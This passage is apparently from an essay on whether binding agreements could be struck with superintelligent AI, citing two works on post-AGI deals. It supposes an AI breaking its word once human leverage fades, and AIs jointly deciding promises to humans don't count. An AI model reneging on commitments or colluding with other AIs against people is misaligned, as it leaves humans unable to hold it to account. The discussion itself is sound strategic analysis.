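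*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues more cautiously that deals to share power would need much stronger enforcement than exists today, and that rash early agreements could do great harm. People might insist on being able to destroy something the AI valued if it broke its word, but as the AI grew, they would be able to reach less and less of what it valued. Other AIs could guarantee the agreement for longer, because they would grow too. They would have a reason to do so if they relied on similar agreements among themselves, unless they all decided that promises to humans didn't count.
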